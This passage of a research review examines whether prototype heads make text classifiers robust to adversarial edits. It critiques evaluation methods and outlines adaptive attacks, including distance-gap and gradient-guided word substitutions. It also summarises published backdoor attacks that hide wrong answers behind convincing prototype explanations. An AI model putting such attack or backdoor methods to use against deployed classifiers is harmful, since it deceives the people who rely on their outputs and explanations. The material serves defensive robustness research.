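| TextFooler | 41.1 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| PWWS | 43.7 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 51.1 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 17.8 |

The prototype heads resemble the model with a genuine improvement more than they do either of the disguised ones. Extreme overconfidence roughly halved TextFooler's success but hardly changed BAE's, while prototypes reduced both by a similar proportion. Extreme overconfidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. The comparison doesn't rule out a milder disturbance, however. The columns also come from different encoders and datasets, so the close match may be a coincidence.

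In the same comparison, high-temperature training kept the softmax head and lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by only one percentage point. If it works as well on the main study's datasets, it would provide much of the benefit of prototypes without them.

### The best of 270 settings

Comparing the most robust of up to 270 prototype settings with a single ordinary classifier favours prototypes even if the settings don't matter. If attack success rates differed between settings only through random variation, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 270 rates would be, on average, about 14 points below the mean.

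The difference between the average and the best settings was 9.8 points. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points would be enough to produce it. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of texts. With 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which alone could account for nearly 4 points of the difference if each setting faced different texts. Random starting positions for the prototypes would add more. But chance probably doesn't explain the full 9.8 points, because the results for strict clustering and two prototypes show that some settings are worse than others.

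Counting wins at the best settings is even less informative. If 271 classifiers were equally robust, with 270 labelled "prototype" and one labelled "softmax", the best prototype classifier would beat the softmax one in 270 cases out of 271. So if the team picked the best setting separately for each test, an ineffective prototype head would win about as often as theirs did, in all 45 direct comparisons and 45 of 48 transferred ones.

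The average over settings is a better guide because it doesn't depend on choosing the best result. Averaged over settings and the five attacks, prototype heads had a lower attack success rate in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset. If the type of head made no difference, each combination would have a roughly even chance of favoring prototype heads, and the chance of all nine doing so would be 1 in 512. Selection may still explain much of the further improvement at the best settings.

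### Better under direct attack, worse on transferred edits

On transferred perturbations, the average prototype head usually did worse than the softmax head. If misleading scores disrupted the attack's search, that would explain part of the contrast with direct attacks, because such scores protect a model only while an attack is querying it. But they wouldn't lower accuracy on transferred perturbations, so the prototype head's worse results there need another explanation.

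Settings that failed to train properly could explain both the lower attack success rate and the lower accuracy on transferred edits. A classifier that labels every IMDB review "positive" has 50% accuracy, with or without edits, and an attack success rate of zero because no edit can change its answer. If 13% of the BERT settings had failed this way and the rest had exactly matched the softmax head, the average attack success rate would have fallen from 89.2% to 77.6%, and accuracy on transferred edits from 81.3% to 77.2%. The published averages are 77.6% and 77.1%. For ELECTRA on IMDB, a 20% failure rate would give 58.2% and 84.3%, compared with published figures of 59.3% and 81.4%.

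This arithmetic shows that the IMDB averages could look as they do without any gain in robustness. A good objection is that a classifier with an attack success rate of zero would have been selected as the best setting, yet the lowest rate at the best ELECTRA settings on IMDB was 27.4%. So either no setting failed completely, or the team excluded such failures from the best results but not from the averages. Publishing the accuracy of every setting on unedited text would show which is true.

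On AG News, prototype heads with BERT and ELECTRA also had slightly higher average accuracy than the softmax head on transferred edits. Failed settings would have lowered that average, so they can't explain the results. But the gains were only 1.5 and 0.9 points, while direct attack success fell by 8.5 and 18.2 points. With BART, accuracy on transferred edits fell from 75.3% with the softmax head to an average of 68.9% with prototype heads.

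An attack that queries a model directly should do at least as much damage as edits transferred from another model, so transferred edits that do more can also reveal that the direct attack's search was disturbed. Raina and colleagues tested the overconfident DDi-AT model on edits that had fooled their ordinary model. Its accuracy was 48.5% on the transferred DeepWordBug edits, compared with 66.7% under a direct DeepWordBug attack. Transferred edits also did more damage for TextFooler and PWWS, but not for BAE. The transferred DeepWordBug edits still left accuracy far above the 22.9% that DeepWordBug reached after calibration, so transfer can expose the problem but doesn't measure its size.

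The main study's figures don't allow this check. Its transferred set contains only texts on which an attack had fooled all three source models, while the direct attacks were also run on texts that were harder to attack. A fair comparison would use the same texts for both.

### Image defences that adaptive attacks broke

An image defence from 2019 shows how compact classes around fixed points can look robust and fail under a better attack. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a fixed centre in the embedding space, placed as far from the other centres as possible. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is half the squared distance between an image's embedding and the centre of its class:

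$$\mathcal{L}_{MMC} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert e - p_y \rVert^2$$

The classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. This is a prototype head with one prototype per class, except that the prototypes stay fixed during training. With squared distances, the decision boundaries are flat, as in a softmax head.

On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 92.9% for a softmax network. Pang and colleagues reported that their network's accuracy fell to 24.8% under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while the softmax network's fell to 3.6%. A softmax network trained with the older centre loss reached only 4.3% under the same attack.

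Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked this network and 12 other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They noticed that this network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The geometry explains these values if the logits are negative squared distances to the class centres. Ten centres of length 10, spread as far apart as possible, have squared distances of about 222 from one another, so an image exactly at its own centre gets a logit of 0 for its class and about −222 for the others. A gap that large causes the same rounding problem as extreme overconfidence in text models.

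Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then stopped using the softmax probabilities and changed each image to bring its embedding closer to the centre of a wrong class, repeating this for every wrong class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with the same limit on pixel changes.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the 2019 paper had no analysis of adaptive attacks, but in that paper Pang and colleagues describe attacks adapted to their loss and report results under them. One version also pulled the embedding towards the centre of another class. These attacks still missed nearly all of the defence's weakness. Unlike Pang and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for each image, but the published accounts don't show whether that explains the whole drop.

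Pang and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, SPSA, which is closer to the text setting. It estimates gradients by making many small random changes to an image and comparing the scores. With 128 samples per estimate, their network kept 57% accuracy and the softmax network 1.2%. With 8,192 samples, their network's accuracy fell to 37%. They took this drop as evidence that the robustness was real, because it brought the result closer to that of the gradient attack. In hindsight, both results were much too high. Robustness could also be overestimated with a text attack that stops after one pass through the words.

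A defence by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, also from 2019, trained many small classifiers to produce the digits of a binary code. Each class had its own codeword, and the defence chose the class whose codeword was nearest to the combined output. This redundancy was meant to force an attack to corrupt several digits at once. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable series of logarithms in the code, and removing it brought accuracy under attack below 20%. They lowered it to less than 5% by trying every wrong class as a target from five random starting points.

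In 2019, Aamir Mustafa and colleagues proposed another related defence, which pulls embeddings towards learned class prototypes at several layers of a network and pushes the classes apart. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein later tested it with their AutoAttack method, which removed almost all of the defence's reported robustness.

These cases show that better class separation in the embedding doesn't guarantee robustness, and that ordinary attacks can fail to reveal the problem. They don't show that prototype heads for text have the same weakness. An image attacker can adjust thousands of pixels along a gradient, whereas a text attacker has a limited choice of words and must preserve the meaning. A prototype head could therefore make text models modestly more robust even though the corresponding image defence fails completely. Most text heads also learn several prototypes and pass the distances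 through a linear layer.

### A decisive test

The strongest version of the test would use an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues add that no automatic procedure can replace an adaptive attack, because each defence needs its own.

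For a nearest-prototype classifier, an attacker could rank edits by how much they reduce

$$\min_{k:\,\mathrm{class}(k)=c} \lVert e - p_k \rVert \; - \; \min_{k:\,\mathrm{class}(k)=y} \lVert e - p_k \rVert$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $c$ is a chosen wrong one. The attack succeeds when this difference becomes negative, and the attacker would repeat it for every wrong class. For a head with a linear layer, the gap between the two classes' logits is more suitable, because the nearest prototype doesn't always decide the class. If the head normalises its distances and has no bias, the attacker should compute that gap before the division.

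The test also needs attacks that use gradients. The gradient with respect to the token vectors estimates how much each possible replacement would change the gap between the classes. HotFlip, a text attack from 2018, works this way. The attacker can then try the most promising replacements in the real model, so an inaccurate estimate wastes queries but never counts as a success. Evaluators should keep increasing the number of queries until the success rate stops rising, and should start several searches from different edits.

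Researchers should test both heads on the same texts with the same range of attacks, including edits made to fool one head and then tried on the other. They should calibrate the temperature of each head before running any score-based attack on it. Athalye and colleagues also recommend recording the most damaging attack for each input rather than averaging the results of each attack separately. If one attack fools a classifier on half the texts and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every text.

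The softmax head needs as much tuning as the prototype head. If developers try 30 combinations of prototype number, distance function and loss weights, they should also try 30 for the softmax head, varying the learning rate, the training temperature and the strength of a centre loss. They would choose the settings using attacks on validation texts, require a minimum accuracy on unedited text, and then run the final attacks once on separate test texts. Training each head several times with different random starting values would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

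A comparison isolates the effect of the head only if the prototype and linear heads receive the same embedding. A prototype head that reads the whole grid of token vectors should therefore be compared with a linear head on the same grid, as well as with the usual linear head on a single vector. If the linear head on the grid is just as robust, the benefit comes from the richer input. A second comparison, with both heads on one fully frozen encoder, would show whether the benefit comes from the decision boundaries or from changes to the encoder's last layer.

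People also need to check the edited texts, because an edit may change which label a reader would choose. Sourati and colleagues describe a successful attack that changes a Wikipedia entry about Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint, so that it describes a "street of North Wales". The prototype model switched from "Agent", the class for people, to "Place". Many readers might also choose "Place", at least until they reached the words "Patron Saint" at the end.

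Annotators should therefore label the edited texts without knowing the original label or which head the attack targeted. An attack would count as successful only if most annotators still chose the original class. This filter can change the comparison between heads as well as the absolute rates. If a more robust head forces the attack to make larger changes, more of that head's recorded failures will be texts whose meaning has changed, and the unfiltered figures will understate its advantage.

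The test must be large enough to detect a realistic difference. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between heads is about ±4.4 percentage points with 1,000 separate texts for each head, and about ±2 points with 5,000. Testing both heads on the same texts usually makes the comparison more precise, because some texts are easy or difficult to attack regardless of which head is used.

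Much of this is feasible. Sourati and colleagues report that each experiment took between 10 minutes and two hours on their hardware. Training 30 settings for each head with three random starts would require 180 runs for one encoder and dataset, or at most 360 hours at that pace, not counting the more compute-intensive attacks and the human checks. A smaller first step would be to calibrate a few models of each kind and repeat the TextFooler and DeepWordBug attacks. If the prototype head's advantage disappeared, there would be little reason to run the rest.

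## Whether readable prototypes resist attack better

A fair test might confirm that prototype heads are harder to fool without showing why. Developers choose these heads mainly because people can read them, so readability may also get credit for any robustness. Sourati and colleagues come close to crediting it when they argue that a prototype model is resilient to small changes in wording because it compares each text with several prototypes that represent different aspects of meaning.

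### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" covers three separate claims. A prototype head is faithful if it computes its decision from the prototypes, so that an explanation based on them describes the actual computation. It is readable if a person can tell what each prototype stands for. It is stable if its prototypes respond to features of a text that remain when an edit preserves its meaning.

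Only stability directly affects robustness. If adversarial edits hardly change a text's distances to the prototypes, they can change its predicted class only if the text was already close to a decision boundary.

Faithful explanations don't guarantee that a prototype head will resist attack. Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. But a head with one prototype per class and squared distances can be rewritten as a softmax head that gives the same probabilities on the same embedding. The same edits therefore fool both heads, even though only the first uses prototypes to explain its predictions.

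A head can also be readable without being stable. In Proto-lm, Xie and colleagues use training texts only to label the prototypes, so deleting the labels would make the model unreadable but leave its predictions unchanged.

Training for readability could still improve robustness if it also happened to produce stable features. The main text experiment showed no sign of this, since heads trained without the interpretability loss were about as robust as the others. Studies of attacks on image models are more informative because several of them measured how the attacks affected the prototype matches themselves.

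### Changing the match without changing the class

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the original 2018 prototype network for images. They trained it on handwritten digits with 15 prototypes, then looked for changes that would spoil the explanation but keep the predicted digit. The core of their attack maximises

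$$D(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $D$ is the root mean square distance from the image to the prototypes of the correct digit, $R$ is the same quantity for all other prototypes, and $\lambda$ balances the two. One penalty discourages changes to the predicted class, and another discourages large distances to the prototypes. Each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range.

Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from its nearest prototype, which also showed a 2. After the attack, its nearest prototype showed a 0 and was 0.94 away, while the two prototypes for 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away. The network still classified the image as a 2 because its linear layer uses the distances to all 15 prototypes. Before the attack, nearly all images in the test set were closer to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other. After it, the distances to same-digit and other-digit prototypes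 had almost the same distribution.

The network remained faithful, since its answers still followed from the distances, and its prototypes still looked like digits, but it was not stable. Zheng and colleagues attribute the instability to the encoder, because nothing in the design requires the encoder to be stable. The network even meets a formal stability condition proposed by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola for self-explaining models. That condition limits how quickly the weights on the features may vary with the input, and this network's weights are constant. Like a certificate for the head alone, the condition does not limit how far the distances can move.

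In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet only if it scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. A network that met this stricter definition of readability would also be stable, because a person sees an image and a slightly altered copy as similar, so the network would have to score them as similar too. This is the best theoretical reason to expect readable prototypes to resist attack better. However, they found that ProtoPNet doesn't meet the definition.

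The "Head on Stomach" experiment attacked a ProtoPNet trained to recognise 200 bird species. It took a prototype that showed a bird's head and changed an image's pixels by at most 8/255 of their range until the network matched that prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. The species prediction stayed correct. A further test measured how often such attacks work by trying to move the match for each of the five most similar prototypes in 200 correctly classified images. An image counted as a success if at least one match moved. The tests also included an ordinary attack on the predicted class.

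| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on unmodified images (%) | Accuracy under ordinary attack (%) | Images with a moved match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

At this attack strength, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell to zero, even though its decisions pass through its prototypes and projection places every prototype on a patch of a real training image. Adversarial training reduced the share of images on which the attack moved a prototype's match by about two-thirds, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 20 points, and the attack still worked on more than a quarter of the images.

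A second experiment shows that prototypes can also mislead people when there is no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. The networks then classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when those species were compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% when no images were compressed. They had learned to use compression traces as evidence. The prototype display did not reveal this, because it still showed parts of birds.

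When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed randomly chosen images from every species during training, accuracy on uncompressed images rose to 76–78%. The similarities also became steadier, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Birds classified by their resemblance to cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) asked whether an accurate model needs meaningful prototypes. They took ProtoViT, a bird classifier that compares image patches with prototype patches by cosine similarity, replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the model. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best encoder, from 86.1% to 83.6% with the second-best, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. When one of these models recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important feature was the similarity between the bird's eye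 and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

The manipulated model that Baniecki and Biecek analyse has 2,000 prototypes, and similarities to that many reference points can preserve most of the information in an embedding, whatever the points depict. For text heads with raw squared distances and embeddings of 768 entries, the earlier algebra shows that any 770 prototypes in general position allow exactly the same class boundaries. A film-review classifier could therefore use embeddings of recipes as its prototypes and still make the same predictions. With only 16 prototypes, the choice of reference points restricts the boundaries much more.

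Baniecki and Biecek also built backdoors, which require control over a model's training. The attacker trains the model to give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image. They attacked PIP-Net, which they trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

In one version, they trained the model to keep its explanation close to the original when the trigger changed the answer. This succeeded on 75% to 91% of images, depending on the encoder and dataset. In the other version, called a "red herring", the explanation could change too, so the model often displayed convincing evidence for the wrong answer. This version succeeded on 78% to 97% of images. In the most successful case, accuracy on ordinary skin images stayed at 87.6%, so a routine test would not have exposed the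 backdoor. Neither would looking through the prototypes, because the images that illustrate them contained no triggers.

### What carries over to text

The success rates don't carry over to text, because text attackers have much less freedom, and a 30% change to every pixel is a large allowance even for images.

The weakness that Zheng and colleagues exploited carries over to text in principle. ProtoTEx follows the same 2018 design, and most text heads also weigh distances to several prototypes. An edit could therefore move a text closest to a prototype of the wrong class without changing the correct prediction. Anyone reading the explanation would then see an unrelated training text presented as the main evidence for a correct answer.

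An image attack that moves a prototype's match from head to stomach has a text counterpart only in models that compare prototypes with parts of a text, because a model that compares whole texts has no match location to change. In ProtoLens, for example, an edit might make a prototype match a different span.

The compression experiment may be the most useful warning. Suppose most of the positive reviews in a training set came from one website and most of the negative ones from another. A prototype could respond to the first site's punctuation or typical review length, even though the training texts nearest to it simply looked like positive reviews. An attacker could then change the predicted class by editing the punctuation, and reading the prototypes would not have revealed this weakness.

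### Three edited Wikipedia entries

Sourati and colleagues give some direct evidence on how text prototypes respond to edits. They trained a BART model with 16 prototypes on DBPedia and looked up the training texts nearest to some of them. Prototype 1 lay near entries on a Marine Corps air station in Okinawa and a Turkish coastal resort, so they labelled it "Place". Prototype 2 lay near entries on a Russian footballer and a character from an American soap opera, so they labelled it "Agent".

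They then listed the two most influential prototypes for three entries, before and after TextFooler edited them:

| Entry | Main edit | Top prototypes before | Top prototypes after | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Catholic Diocese of Barra | "Diocese" to "Bishop" and "Episcopal seat" | 1 and 14 (Place, Place) | 1 and 14 (Place, Place) | Place, unchanged |
| Inta Ezergailis | "professor emerita" to "poet and scholar" | 2 and 8 (Agent, Agent) | 2 and 7 (Agent, Work) | Agent, unchanged |
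| Saint Eigrad | "saint" to "street" | 2 and 8 (Agent, Agent) | 1 and 14 (Place, Place) | Agent to Place |

Sourati and colleagues write that the model classified the first two entries correctly because the prototypes stayed the same. In their table, however, prototype 7, labelled "Work", replaced prototype 8 for the Ezergailis entry. The model still classified that entry correctly, so the example supports a weaker claim, that a head can tolerate some change in the prototypes behind its prediction. The replacement may have occurred because the edited entry describes a poet, which would bring it closer to entries on books and other creative works.

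Keeping the same prototypes after an edit isn't always right either, and it would be a mistake if the edit changed the subject completely. The Barra entry is less clear. Its edited title refers to a bishop, who is a person, so the title belongs under "Agent", but the rest of the entry still describes an episcopal seat in Brazil, which makes "Place" defensible.

Of the three edits, only the Eigrad one changed the prediction, and it is doubtful as an attack because many readers might also choose "Place". Sourati and colleagues call it a misspelling. TextFooler may have treated "saint" and "street" as interchangeable because both are abbreviated "St", but they mean different things, and the prototypes followed the literal meaning. The example therefore gives little evidence of how the prototypes respond to edits that keep the meaning.

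The labels raise a more basic problem for the argument that prototypes capture different aspects of meaning. Sourati and colleagues observed that the features associated with their prototypes depended mostly on the class labels of the nearest training texts. If a prototype stands for little more than "place", a person who knows the model relied on it learns little beyond the predicted class. Several such prototypes also aren't independent reasons for the decision.

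### A shift in prototypes as an alarm

A successful attack on a faithful prototype head must change at least one distance between the input and a prototype. But a successful attack on a softmax head also changes the logits, and either change helps the defender only if they can recognise it as a sign of an attack.

The table includes both versions of the Eigrad entry, so readers can see that its prototypes changed. A deployed classifier usually receives only the edited text, so it can't make this comparison. It could instead flag texts whose top prototypes belong to different classes. In these three examples, that rule would flag the edited Ezergailis entry, which the model classified correctly, and miss the edited Eigrad entry, whose top two prototypes both belong to the wrong class. Three selected examples can't show how often either error occurs.

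A defender could also correct each text's spelling or replace its unusual words, then check whether the prototypes change. This might well catch the word "street" in an entry about a patron saint. But the defender could also compare softmax probabilities before and after the edits, so prototypes would need to detect more attacks than the probabilities do to justify their use.

The distance to the nearest prototype is a more promising signal, at least in the digits experiment. Zheng and colleagues print the distances for five images. The smallest distance for each image was between 0.14 and 0.47 before the attack and between 0.51 and 0.95 afterwards, so a threshold of 0.5 would have separated the original images from the attacked ones. But these are only five examples, and although the attack penalised large distances, it didn't have to keep them below a threshold. An adaptive attack would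 have to do so while also changing the predicted class. The second requirement could make the first harder or easier to meet, since a text that comes to resemble a typical member of the wrong class is close to a prototype and would not be flagged.

The attack by Zheng and colleagues disturbs the explanation but leaves the predicted class correct. An attacker could use a similar method to cause false alarms, sending many correctly classified texts to human reviewers and hiding a few successful attacks among them.

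### What people learn from prototypes

An alarm also depends on whether people can judge the evidence they receive. Das and colleagues tested this by collecting 540 responses from online workers on 20 sentences from the propaganda dataset. They chose the sentences so that ProtoTEx was right on half of them, and told the participants this. Each explanation consisted of five training sentences, one for each of the five most influential prototypes.

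Without any explanation, participants were correct 59% of the time when judging whether a sentence contained propaganda. Showing five randomly chosen training sentences lowered this to 44%. The effect of real explanations depended on whether the model was right. Participants who saw both the model's prediction and its explanation were correct 84% of the time when the model was always right, but only 26% of the time when it was always wrong. With the always-wrong model, participants who saw the explanation without the prediction were correct 38% of the time.

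This matters for attacks because a successful attack makes the model wrong by definition. When the model was wrong, the explanations seem to have led people to make the same mistake instead of helping them notice it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sentences the model misclassified may also have been harder for people, and the 59% appears to cover all 20 sentences. The model's mistakes were also not caused by attacks, and a strange misspelling might make people more suspicious.

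In a second task, a test of simulatability, participants tried to predict the model's answer from the five training sentences. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones, but they said they couldn't tell in 8% of cases with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% with random ones. When they did make a prediction, they were right about 54% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones, so the prototypes made people more willing to answer but did not make their answers more accurate.

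Xie and colleagues test Proto-lm for simulatability and faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they find the prototypes most similar to a text, set those prototypes' weights in the linear layer to zero, and measure how much the model's confidence changes, a measure called comprehensiveness. They also measure sufficiency, which is how much confidence the model loses when it keeps only the selected prototypes. If removing those prototypes causes a large drop in confidence and keeping only them causes a small one, the model's decision depends on them.

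This test, like the earlier ones that removed prototypes, cannot measure robustness because it doesn't change the text. A model could get a perfect score and still switch to the wrong prototypes after a one-word edit.

### How readable prototypes could still help

Prototypes could make a classifier more robust indirectly, by helping developers find and repair its weaknesses. After the attack on the Eigrad entry, a developer could see that the model had matched it with an air base and a seaside resort, and add more training entries on saints whose descriptions mention places. Xie and colleagues show something similar for misclassified reviews, plotting each review by its similarity to one positive and one negative prototype so a developer can see which one led to the error. They acknowledge that ordinary sentence embeddings allow similar analyses after training, though prototypes have the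 advantage of being part of the computation.

Prototypes help diagnose a fault only if they reveal it. In the compression experiment, the pictures of the prototypes did not show the fault. Hoffmann and colleagues found it by comparing how similar each image was to its top prototype with and without compression. That comparison uses the prototypes, but a drop in accuracy on uncompressed images could reveal a similar fault in a classifier without them.

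People could also correct the prototypes directly. ProtoPDebug, a 2023 system by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues, uses human feedback to correct prototype networks for images. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that it could defend against manipulation, but they didn't test this. But people can reject only the faults they notice, and Baniecki and Biecek warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to look for a resemblance and then find one. Their manipulated model matched black wings to black car doors and an orange bird to an orange car, which can look almost reasonable. In text, two enthusiastic reviews would probably look alike to most readers even if the model had matched them by length.

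Distances to prototypes might still reveal unusual inputs. There is a geometric reason to expect this from heads whose similarity scores fall with distance, and PIP-Net's developers had reported good results. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce them. Their PIP-Net models, trained on skin lesions or X-rays, classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. Different training data may partly explain the discrepancy. But a bird photograph is much further from a skin lesion than an edited review is from its original, so a detector that fails on bird photographs is unlikely to flag edited reviews.

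An experiment could measure the indirect benefit by giving two groups of developers the same classifier and the same successful attacks, but showing only one group the prototypes behind each mistake. Both groups would have equal time to repair and retrain their model, and the experimenters would then attack both models with new edits. If the models from the group that saw the prototypes resisted better, readability would have improved robustness by helping developers make better repairs.
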